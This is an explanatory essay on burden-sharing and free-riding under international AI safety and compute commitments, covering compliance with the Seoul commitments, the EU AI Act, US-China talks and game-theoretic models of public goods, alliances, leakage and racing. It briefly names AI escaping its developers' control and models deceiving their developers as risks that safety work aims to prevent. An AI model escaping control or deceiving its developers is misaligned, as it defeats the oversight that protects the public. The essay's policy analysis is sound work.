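# Burden-sharing and free-riding under international AI safety and compute commitments

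## What states and companies have promised, and what free-riding on it means

Burden-sharing is how the members of a joint effort divide the work and sacrifices it involves. Here the effort is to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developers' control. Since 2023 governments and AI companies have made promises to help prevent this. Some have kept their promises, some have not, and many states and firms never made any, so the burden falls on fewer parties than planned. As in taxation, climate policy and disarmament, the question is whether those who still carry it owe more, the same, or less when others don't do their part.

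The promises concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The threshold rises as the technology improves, so a company can leave the category just by falling behind.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run these models. Engineers measure a training run's compute in arithmetic operations and a data centre's in chips. Regulators are interested in compute because large clusters of chips are expensive and hard to hide, while a model's abilities can't be seen from outside.

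In pre-release safety testing, a developer, or an outside body it gives access to, tries to make a new model do dangerous things before the public can use it. Testers might ask the model to break into a simulated company network or give working instructions for making a pathogen, then check whether the safeguards hold. This takes skilled staff and time. The time is the greater burden, because a competitor may release first.

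Compute reporting requires a developer or data-centre owner to tell an authority when a training run or a stock of chips exceeds a set size. The authority learns from these reports where to look, but reporting alone does not restrain anyone.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits the companies to assessing the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold, they would not develop or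 deploy it. Each company would publish a safety framework setting this out by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

The text calls all of this voluntary. It also lets each company set its own thresholds, though the company should take advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government. A company may change its approach later if it publicly explains why. It would therefore break its word by quietly ignoring a threshold, but not by raising the threshold and explaining the change. That leaves publishing a framework as the only pledge with a deadline and a result that any outsider can check.

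Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what each company had published by March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline.

| | First sixteen signatories | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
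| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | none |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

Twelve of the twenty companies kept their promise, although xAI's document was still marked as a draft. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung covered only AI that runs on its devices. By December 2025 xAI had removed the "draft" label, but METR still listed the same six companies as having published nothing. None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax) had produced a framework.

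Twelve out of twenty probably makes the companies look better than they should, because writing a document is the easy part. It is harder to give outsiders access, delay a release or, in the extreme case, cancel one. There is little evidence on those, and what exists looks worse. At an earlier summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to pre-release testing. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* relays a report by Politico that in late April 2024 three of the four had yet to give the British government's AI safety institute the access they had agreed to. This is a single second-hand report from the scheme's first months, so it shows a slow start more than a settled refusal.

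Governments promised less at Seoul than the companies did. Twenty-seven nations agreed only to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Under their text, the companies are to align their own thresholds with "relevant international agreements", but the governments had no agreed thresholds.

### What the law adds in Europe and the United States

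The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much firmer. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on all providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based. All providers must publish a summary of their training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also keep technical documentation, unless the model is free and open-source and does not carry "systemic risk". Models with systemic risk face heavier duties, and the Act presumes that risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's timetable gave the Commission power to fine providers of general-purpose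 models from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act requires developers to report compute and sets a penalty for failing to do so, but it does not cap compute or cover models that a state uses solely for military purposes. A developer that keeps a model off the European market mostly avoids the Act's requirements.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the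 release of another model at the government's request. Companies may consider these events when deciding whether to volunteer. Outsiders cannot easily judge who has complied, since the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

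### The talks between the United States and China

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement that excluded either country would leave much of the risk unaddressed. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

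A second attempt began in May 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents. The Americans kept chip export controls out of that conversation, as Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) notes. Beijing did not answer immediately, but within the week, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two announcements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, match almost word for word, except that the American one calls the technology "super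 intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

The proposal is now an agreement, though a thin one. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the public statements in mid-November still did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert. A duty to warn is hard to breach when neither side has defined what calls for a warning. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, but the dialogue carries no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

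Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, it rests on one official's account, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

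No state has yet signed a treaty that limits the compute used to train frontier models or lets inspectors check it, though several researchers have drafted such treaties. The only limits on compute between the United States and China are those that Washington imposes on Beijing. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. China has promised nothing in return for these controls, so it breaks no promise by building its own chips instead.

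### Why safety invites free-riding

Economists call something a public good when one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others (it is non-rivalrous) and nobody can keep others from enjoying it (it is non-excludable). A stable climate is the usual global example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. If careful developers prevent a catastrophe, they prevent it for everyone, including the states and firms that did nothing to help. But the burden of testing and delay falls only on the careful developers.

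Not all safety work is a public good. A company can keep a new testing method secret or share it only with partners, which makes the method what economists call a club good. A company can also profit from making its chatbot give fewer wrong answers. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety work also makes models more capable, so sharing it freely creates other dangers. The public good in the strict sense is the absence of catastrophe, which a developer cannot charge anyone for.

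Free-riding means benefiting from the safety that others' efforts produce without doing one's own part. To see why this is tempting, suppose two parties, A and B, each decide whether to make a safety effort, say three months of testing before a release. A party that makes the effort loses 3 units, and the resulting reduction in the risk of catastrophe is worth 2 units to each party. The table shows each party's net gain or loss.

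| | B makes the effort | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes the effort** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: −1, B: 2 |
| **A does not** | A: 2, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B makes the effort, A gets 1 by joining in and 2 by holding back. If B does not, A gets −1 by going alone and 0 by holding back. A does better by holding back either way, and so does B, so both end up with 0 when they could each have had 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, where *b* is the benefit each party gets from one party's effort, *c* is the cost of that effort, and *n* is the number of parties. The group as a whole then gains from each effort, but the party making it loses.

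The temptation to free-ride is stronger in a larger group. Suppose there are twenty companies, as at Seoul, contributing still costs 3, and each contribution gives every company a benefit of 0.5. If all twenty contribute, each ends up with 7. If one drops out, it gets 9.5 and the other nineteen lose only 0.5 each, which they may not notice.

The table makes assumptions that may not hold for AI, including that both parties have the same stake. A party with enough to lose may find the effort worthwhile whatever others do. If A's own effort were worth 4 units to A, more than the 3 it gives up, A would make the effort even if B free-rides. Blomquist and colleagues, following the economist Mancur Olson, describe great powers as a possible "privileged group" of this kind, but warn that these powers, acting alone, may also provoke each other into racing.

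Another assumption is that each effort does some good by itself. Suppose instead that one careless developer is enough to cause the catastrophe, so that safety, worth 4 units to each party, requires effort from both. Each gets 1 if both try. A party that holds back while the other tries gets 0, so its only reason to hold back is fear that the other side will. But if the party that skips testing also gains a market or military lead worth 2 units, it gets 2 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 it would get by trying. Much therefore depends on how valuable governments and companies think a lead is. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

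### Four ways of not doing one's part

The payoff table has a single column for "B does not", whatever B's reason. That reason matters a great deal for what A may fairly say or do about it, though it may hardly affect A's safety.

A party that breaks a promise it could have kept is in breach, and is a defector. Mistral AI agreed at Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and METR still listed none in December. Mistral can't plausibly say it was unable to publish one, since Magic, a small start-up, did. The promise was voluntary, so Mistral broke no law by missing it, but the other signatories can still insist that Mistral keep it.

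A party may be a non-participant, meaning that it never made the promise. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, is not among the twenty Seoul signatories, so nobody can accuse it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Staying out does not prove that a firm is free-riding, and DeepSeek has joined a Chinese set of commitments with similar content. If a non-participant really does nothing, the others can try to persuade it, offer it something for joining, or penalize it for staying out.

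Lawful withdrawal is harder to illustrate because there is no AI treaty to withdraw from. The closest example is the end of the Geneva channel. Neither government had bound itself to continue the talks, so letting them lapse broke no obligation, although both sides lost a working contact. A party that leaves by a permitted route has kept its word, and the sensible response is usually to ask what terms would bring it back.

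Finally, a party may be unable to comply. One of the twenty-seven governments at Seoul might want to help test frontier models but have no trained evaluators, no large computing cluster and no developer willing to give it access to models. Penalising that government would produce no additional testing, but lending it staff and computing time might. However, a government that is unwilling to comply has every reason to claim it is unable to, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the difference.

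## What a fair share of the burden is

To call a party a free-rider, the others need to know what its fair share was. They also need to know their own fair shares, since some philosophers, including Liam Murphy, hold that no one can have a duty to do more than their fair share.

### What there is to divide

AI safety commitments burden the parties in several ways. Testing is a heavier burden for small companies because much of its expense is the same whatever the company's size. If a model would earn $10 million a day, holding it back for thirty days costs its developer about $300 million, less if customers wait and more if they leave for good. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from competitive dynamics and from governance failure at 14 to 17% under business as usual. These are also the conditions in which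 a cautious developer falls behind.

An inspector who checks what a data centre's chips are doing may learn secrets, such as how a company trains its models or what military work a state runs on the same machines. The parties may also have to pay for a common body, such as an inspectorate. Penalising a defector also burdens the state that does it. For example, if it stops selling chips to the defector, it loses the sales and risks retaliation.

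Money is the easiest of these burdens to divide, because one party can cover another's expenses but can't take on its loss of secrecy. A party that has been delayed more or lost more secrecy than the others therefore has a case for paying less.

### Four ways to divide it

The simplest rule is that everyone contributes the same amount. It works well among equals because nobody can ask for an exception without looking selfish. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, imagines four farmers who each graze four sheep on a shared pasture. Each sheep eats 10 units of grass a day, but the pasture grows only 120, enough for twelve sheep. The obvious answer is to allow each farmer three sheep, which the farmers can enforce by counting them.

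He then makes the farmers different. One is old and keeps three sheep, another keeps six, a third raises a larger and more productive breed, and the fourth earns a living from an elephant that eats over half the grass. Each has a respectable argument that the others should cut back. Nobody gives way, and the pasture collapses. States differ at least as much as these farmers, and an equal payment would take as much from Luxembourg as from the United States. Equal treatment makes more sense per model than per state, and the EU AI Act assigns its testing duties per model.

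Another option is to charge each party for the risk it creates. A developer that profits from a risky model seems to have a stronger duty to contain the risk than the strangers who share it. The charge also gives the developer a reason to create less risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes close to this view, concluding that primary responsibility should stay with the developers of general-purpose AI and those who govern them. But AI risk is harder to measure than carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and countries have decades of emissions records. The worst harm from AI has not happened yet, so any figure for a party's contribution is a forecast. Compute is a convenient proxy, but a careless developer with 1% of the world's chips may be more dangerous than a careful one with 20%.

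Countries could divide the burden by ability to pay. A million dollars means more forgone clinics and schools in a poor country than in a rich one, so asking rich countries to pay more makes the sacrifices more equal. However, a rich country with no AI industry would then pay heavily to contain a danger it did nothing to create. Income is also a poor measure of whether a country can do some of the work. A rich country without an AI industry could fund evaluators but might not have any to lend.

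Parties could also pay in proportion to what they gain from safety. As long as the total gain exceeds the total cost, no party would pay more than it gains, so each would have a reason to accept its share. But each would also have a reason to understate how much it values safety. Researchers on military alliances have had to guess at each ally's gain. Sandler and Shimizu's *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, for example, describes a method that averages each ally's shares of NATO's income, population and exposed borders, weighted equally because nobody knows the right weights. There is also a moral problem if "gain" means what people would pay to avoid a catastrophe, because the rich can pay more and their lives would therefore count for more.

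### Dividing a 100-million-dollar inspection budget

Suppose four states that together have all the world's AI compute set up an inspectorate costing $100 million a year. Arden is large and rich, with 70% of the compute and 50% of the four states' combined national income. Brenia, a big industrial economy, has 20% of the compute and 30% of the income. Cove is tiny but has built many large data centres, so it has 8% of the compute and 2% of the income. Dara is populous and poor, with 2% of the compute and 18% of the income.

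In the first year the four paid only $90 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what each paid and what it owed under three rules, with its surplus or shortfall in brackets.

| | Paid | Owed under equal shares | Owed by share of compute | Owed by national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 48 | 25 (+23) | 70 (−22) | 50 (−2) |
| Brenia | 20 | 25 (−5) | 20 (0) | 30 (−10) |
| Cove | 8 | 25 (−17) | 8 (0) | 2 (+6) |
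| Dara | 14 | 25 (−11) | 2 (+12) | 18 (−4) |
| **Total** | **90** | **100** | **100** | **100** |

The total shortfall is $10 million however fair shares are calculated, but the state most to blame changes. If shares are equal, Cove contributes far too little and Arden looks generous. If they are based on compute, Arden is $22 million short and Cove paid exactly what it owed. If they are based on national income, Brenia has the largest shortfall.

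Small changes within a rule also affect what each state owes. If the states exempted Dara because its people are poor and divided the budget among the other three by income, Brenia's shortfall would grow to about $17 million and Dara's whole payment would be more than it owed.

Each state will probably argue for the rule under which it owes least, so Arden would favour equal shares, Brenia and Dara shares based on compute, and Cove shares based on national income. Zeckhauser describes the same behaviour in climate talks. The United States emitted far more greenhouse gas per head than China but far less per dollar of national income, so he expected China to favour limits per head and the United States limits per dollar. In pledges made before the 2015 Paris conference, countries chose their own baseline years. Russia pledged to stay at 70 to 75% of its 1990 emissions, which required no cut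 from the level it had already reached.

Once the four states agree to a formula, a state that can pay the amount it owes but doesn't is a defector, even if it was right that the formula is unfair.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate negotiators dealt with this quarrel by compromising in the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which gives its parties "common but differentiated responsibilities". All parties share a duty to protect the climate, but developed countries should take the lead, because they had produced most of the emissions by then and could better afford to cut them. This combines contribution to the problem with ability to pay, but the negotiators did not specify how much each should count.

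The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the idea by listing the developed countries that would accept binding limits on their emissions, while developing countries accepted none. China, which had no limit, overtook the United States as the largest emitter within about a decade. The United States never ratified the protocol, and its Senate had objected in advance to exempting developing countries.

Blomquist and colleagues cite the climate principle as a parallel for AI but don't propose a formula. They report that developing countries may fear safety rules will slow their access to AI, much as they once feared that emissions limits would hold back their industry. They also warn that calling safety a global public good could make the leading developers and their host states less accountable, since each could leave the work to others. They therefore want poorer countries to receive skills and knowledge,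 and the leading developers to remain accountable for what they build.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes assigning obligations by a country's level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation". It draws on the climate principle and the World Trade Organization's special treatment of developing countries, which includes longer deadlines. But the criteria conflict for China, which counts as a developing country under the climate convention and hosts several of the world's leading AI developers. Its level of development would reduce its obligations, while its technological capacity would increase them. One solution is to use different criteria for different burdens. Technological capacity seems the better basis for deciding who should test frontier models, and income for deciding who should pay the inspectors.

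### Unequal burdens without a broken promise

In 1965 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser for an argument that would persuade America's NATO allies to spend more on defence. They instead explained why the allies spent so little.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, assume that each ally acts in its own interest and that defence is a public good within the alliance. Let *v* be the value an ally places on one more unit of defence, which falls as the total grows, and let *c* be the cost of a unit. An ally keeps buying until its own *v* has fallen to *c*. Suppose two allies are alike except that one has twice as many people, and so values each unit twice as much. When the larger ally stops buying, the smaller one values another unit at only half of *c*, so in this extreme case it buys nothing.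 The split is less lopsided if the larger ally grows more reluctant to give up other things as it spends more on defence, but it still bears a disproportionate share. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the two also end up with less than would suit them jointly, since they would do best to keep buying until the sum of their two values had fallen to *c*.

The NATO figures for 1964 fitted this fairly well. The United States spent 9% of its national product on defence, Britain 7%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across fourteen members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. Portugal was an exception at 7.7%, but it was also fighting to keep its colonies. Alliance treaties don't usually specify how members will share the burden, so Luxembourg was not breaking a promise. Olson and Zeckhauser drew no moral conclusion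 from the pattern and thought that lecturing the small allies about fairness would be useless and divisive.

They recommended changing the incentives by having members pay agreed percentages of each additional cost. NATO already did this for shared infrastructure such as pipelines and depots, and there the pattern reversed, with larger economies spending a smaller share of their income (a correlation of −0.54). In 1960 the United States had about 63% of the members' combined income and paid 37% of the infrastructure bill. This may be partly because the facilities were in Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries. But the contrast persists. In 2025 the United States accounted for 52% of NATO's combined economy and 60% of its defence spending, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*, but its share of the alliance's common funds is about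 14.9%, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026).

Later research casts doubt on the claim about size. Sandler and Shimizu review a series of studies in which the correlation largely disappears after about 1967, when NATO moved away from relying on massive nuclear retaliation. Conventional forces protect the country that fields them more than they protect distant allies, so small members had more reason to pay for their own. Sandler and Shimizu found the correlation again only in 2010, the last year they examined.

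Plümper and Neumayer, in *Free-Riding in Alliances*, object to the original test. The United States has military interests worldwide, so its high spending doesn't show that Denmark is free-riding. They instead measured how well each ally's spending kept pace with American and Soviet increases between 1956 and 1988. Most allies lagged, but the smallest lagged no more than the rest. Excluding Portugal, allies whose capitals were further from Moscow lagged more. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of the combined economy free-ride.

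Distance from Russia now matters too. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) reports NATO estimates that Lithuania will spend 5.33% of GDP on defence in 2026, Estonia 5.11% and Latvia 4.92%, against just over 3% for the United States. This fits the broader version of Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, in which the ally with the most at stake pays the most, whatever its size. For AI, this suggests that the state that feels most threatened may spend the most on safety, and that its higher spending is not evidence that other states have defected.

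Once allies agree on a spending target, they can hold a low spender to a number it accepted. ICDS expects Slovenia to spend 1.61% of GDP on defence in 2026, less than the 2% that the allies agreed in 2014 to aim for. They could not have held Luxembourg to a target in 1964, because they had not agreed on one.

### Correcting the burden by sharing benefits

If some parties bear too much of the burden, the others can compensate them without changing the original contributions. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) uses "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to widen international access to the gains from AI. A state could share the means of developing AI, such as chips, data and skilled staff, give access to finished models, or transfer money, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them. Governments may also offer these benefits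 to persuade a state to join an agreement, but when the purpose is compensation, the natural amount is the excess burden the state bears.

Suppose the four states agree that compute is the fair basis for the inspection budget but set contributions by national income, because chips are easier to hide than an economy. Dara then pays $18 million instead of its fair share of $2 million, and Arden pays $50 million instead of $70 million. Arden could compensate Dara with $16 million worth of access to its models. Brenia has overpaid by $10 million, so Arden would still owe it $4 million and Cove would owe it $6 million.

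It is hard to decide what counts as $16 million worth. Access at list price might cost Arden very little to provide, and Dara might have preferred the money. Dennis and colleagues point out that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets would spread the technology anyway, and Arden would then be paying its debt with something Dara could soon have bought cheaply. Sharing chips or powerful models may also spread dangerous capabilities, which would undo some of the safety the inspections provide. A state that can cut off access can also pressure those who depend on it.

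Cash avoids most of these problems and is probably the best way to correct a cash overpayment. It works less well for a burden like lost secrecy, which has no market price.

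## When extra effort can make up for a defector

When the four-state inspectorate was $10 million short, any member could have covered the gap by paying more. But if one developer skips a safety test, others can't make up for it by testing their own models twice, because those tests reveal nothing about the untested model.

Whether compliant parties owe extra effort depends first on whether that effort would help. Kugelberg and Stemplowska illustrate this in *Partial Compliance Theory* with a case from the philosopher Peter Singer, in which ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults stand on the shore. If each adult could rescue all ten children, one who stays after the others leave can still save everyone. If rescuing even one child takes all ten adults, the one who stays can't save any of them.

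### Three ways that efforts combine

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists usually treat the supply of a public good as the sum of each party's contributions, but that other rules are possible. Let *x*ᵢ be party *i*'s contribution and *X* the amount everyone enjoys. Under summation, *X* is the total of all the *x*ᵢ. Under the weakest-link rule, *X* is the smallest *x*ᵢ, as when each party maintains one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, *X* is the largest *x*ᵢ, as when several teams look for a cure and only one needs to find it.

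Suppose three parties have each promised to contribute 5 units, and one of them contributes only 2.

| | *X* if all contribute 5 | *X* if one contributes 2 | What the other two can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 15 | 12 | Contribute 6.5 each |
| Weakest link | 5 | 2 | Nothing |
| Best shot | 5 | 5 | Nothing more is needed |

The rule also affects how tempting it is to defect. Under weakest link, a party that cuts its contribution to 2 also cuts its own benefit to 2. Under best shot it loses nothing, because it still gets the 5 that someone else supplies. Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall in public goods is therefore milder under weakest link than under summation, and worse under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in the laboratory and found that people behaved as the theory predicts.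 So defecting is least tempting where nobody can make up for it, provided that the defector gains nothing else, such as the lead a developer might get by skipping testing.

The economist Scott Barrett later applied these categories to global problems. His examples, in Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, are an asteroid, smallpox and the climate. One country could deflect an asteroid for everybody, and would have strong reason to. Eradicating smallpox required every country to eliminate it. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts, success everywhere else would not have ended the disease. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and Barrett doubts that eradication would succeed today. The climate depends on total emissions, so one country can offset another's excess by cutting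 its own emissions further, but each would rather leave the extra cuts to others.

### Which AI commitments work in which way

Safety research is close to best shot. If one laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its developers, the others can use it whether or not they helped. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) explains when someone will pay for a good of this kind. If one country gains more than the whole cost, it will probably pay alone, like the great powers in Olson's "privileged group". If no country gains that much but all of them together do, some have to pool their money. For example, if a research programme costs $300 million and is worth $200 million to each of three countries, none will fund it alone, but any two can split the cost and each gain $50 million, even if the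 third pays nothing.

However, research is a best-shot good only until a method is discovered, because the method protects nobody from a developer that doesn't use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that developing better tools does little by itself to get them adopted. Its contributors worry that some incidents will keep happening even though established practices could prevent them.

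Inspection funding is a summation good, since a dollar from Arden buys as much of an inspector's time as a dollar from Cove. But extra money buys only staff and equipment, not access to a data centre whose owner refuses to admit inspectors.

Compute reporting is close to a weakest-link problem, because one party's report gives no information about another's chips. Disease reporting has the same problem. When SARS broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, which prevented other countries from protecting themselves, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. Honest reporting by Canada could not have replaced the missing report from China. Barrett notes that China was not breaking the rules, which at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

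Model testing is also near weakest link if a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome, and cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes were probably far from the frontier. Even when testing is near weakest link, how much careful developers can do about a careless one depends on the numbers.

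### Five developers, one of which skips testing

Suppose five developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if they test their models and a 2% chance if they don't. These figures are purely illustrative. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so that what happens at one developer makes no difference to the chance of a catastrophe at another. The world avoids catastrophe only if all five do, so the total risk is

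1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅),

where *p*₁ is the first developer's risk, and so on. If all five test, the total is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. If one does not, it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.995⁴, or about 3.9%.

To bring the total back to 2.5%, the other four would each have to cut their own risk from 0.5% to about 0.12%. That is a further cut of about three quarters, the same proportion as their first round of tests achieved. The second cut would probably be harder, because the first tests will have caught the flaws that are easiest to find.

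If the defector's own risk is 3%, the other four developers cannot restore the original total. Even if they eliminated their own risks, for instance by closing down, 3% would remain. The highest defector's risk they can offset is just under 2.5%, because at 0.5% each they have only about 2 percentage points of risk to remove. They also cannot restore the original total if there are two defectors at 2% each, who together create a risk of almost 4%.

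When risks are this small, the total is very nearly the sum of the five individual risks. Testing therefore works like a summation good at first, because compliant developers can offset a defector's risk by reducing their own. Once they have no risk of their own left to remove, it works like a weakest-link good, and only the defector can lower the total further.

The other four still have reason to keep testing even if they can't bring the total risk back to its original level. When the defector's risk is 3%, the total is about 4.9% if the others keep testing and 10.5% if they stop. Extra effort also helps when it only partly makes up for the defector. If the defector's risk is 2% and the other four cut theirs from 0.5% to 0.4% each, the total falls from 3.9% to 3.6%.

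### When the risks are not independent

Frontier developers train similar models by similar methods, so their models may share the same hidden flaws. In the extreme case, anything that would cause a catastrophe at a careful developer would also cause one at a careless developer. The total risk is then the largest individual risk, which is 0.5% if all five test and 2% if one does not. This total is lower than it would be if the risks were independent, but the compliant developers can't compensate for the defector, because the total would stay at 2% even if they cut their own risks to zero. They can still look for the shared flaw and publish a fix, which helps if the defector is willing to apply it.

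Similarity may also change how developers behave. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are more likely to release products prematurely to be first when their technologies are more closely correlated. They also describe the opposite failure, where each firm waits to learn from its rivals' experiments.

The independence assumption also rules out any effect of one developer's conduct on another's risk. Compliant developers might lower the defector's risk, for instance by building defences against its mistakes. They might also raise it. If holding back sends work to a careless developer or encourages it to hurry, the added risk has to be weighed against the benefits of restraint.

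### Leakage

Climate policy is the usual precedent. Barrett warns that if only a few countries cut emissions, industries that emit a lot of carbon will probably move production elsewhere and raise emissions there. Economists call this leakage and measure it by dividing the increase abroad by the cut at home. If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 20 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 20% and global emissions still fall by 80 tonnes. Estimates for actual climate policies vary but are mostly well below 100%, so a country that acts alone usually still reduces global emissions.

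That reassurance doesn't apply to AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but a training run is more dangerous when a careless developer does it. Let *ℓ* be the share of the restricted activity that moves elsewhere and *k* the risk of that activity after it moves, relative to before. Restraint reduces the total risk only if *ℓk* is less than 1. In the five-developer example, the untested model is four times as risky as a tested one, so *k* is 4 and restraint increases the total risk once more than a quarter of the activity leaks. A leakage rate of 30% would leave a climate policy 70% effective, but with this AI restriction it would leave the total risk higher than if there were no restriction.

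Nobody has measured this leakage rate for frontier AI. A company can rent chips in another country much faster than it can move a steelworks, which suggests the rate is high. But few places have enough advanced chips for a frontier training run, and few firms have the staff. The rate probably differs between commitments. A month of extra testing may send some customers to a rival for a month, while a permanent cap on compute gives developers a reason to relocate.

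### Racing

A careful developer's restraint could also change how fast its rivals go. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of a race to the bottom in AI, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's own *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team also feels some enmity *e* towards the others, from 0 if it does not care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

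Take the version where no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

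*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than that. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions.

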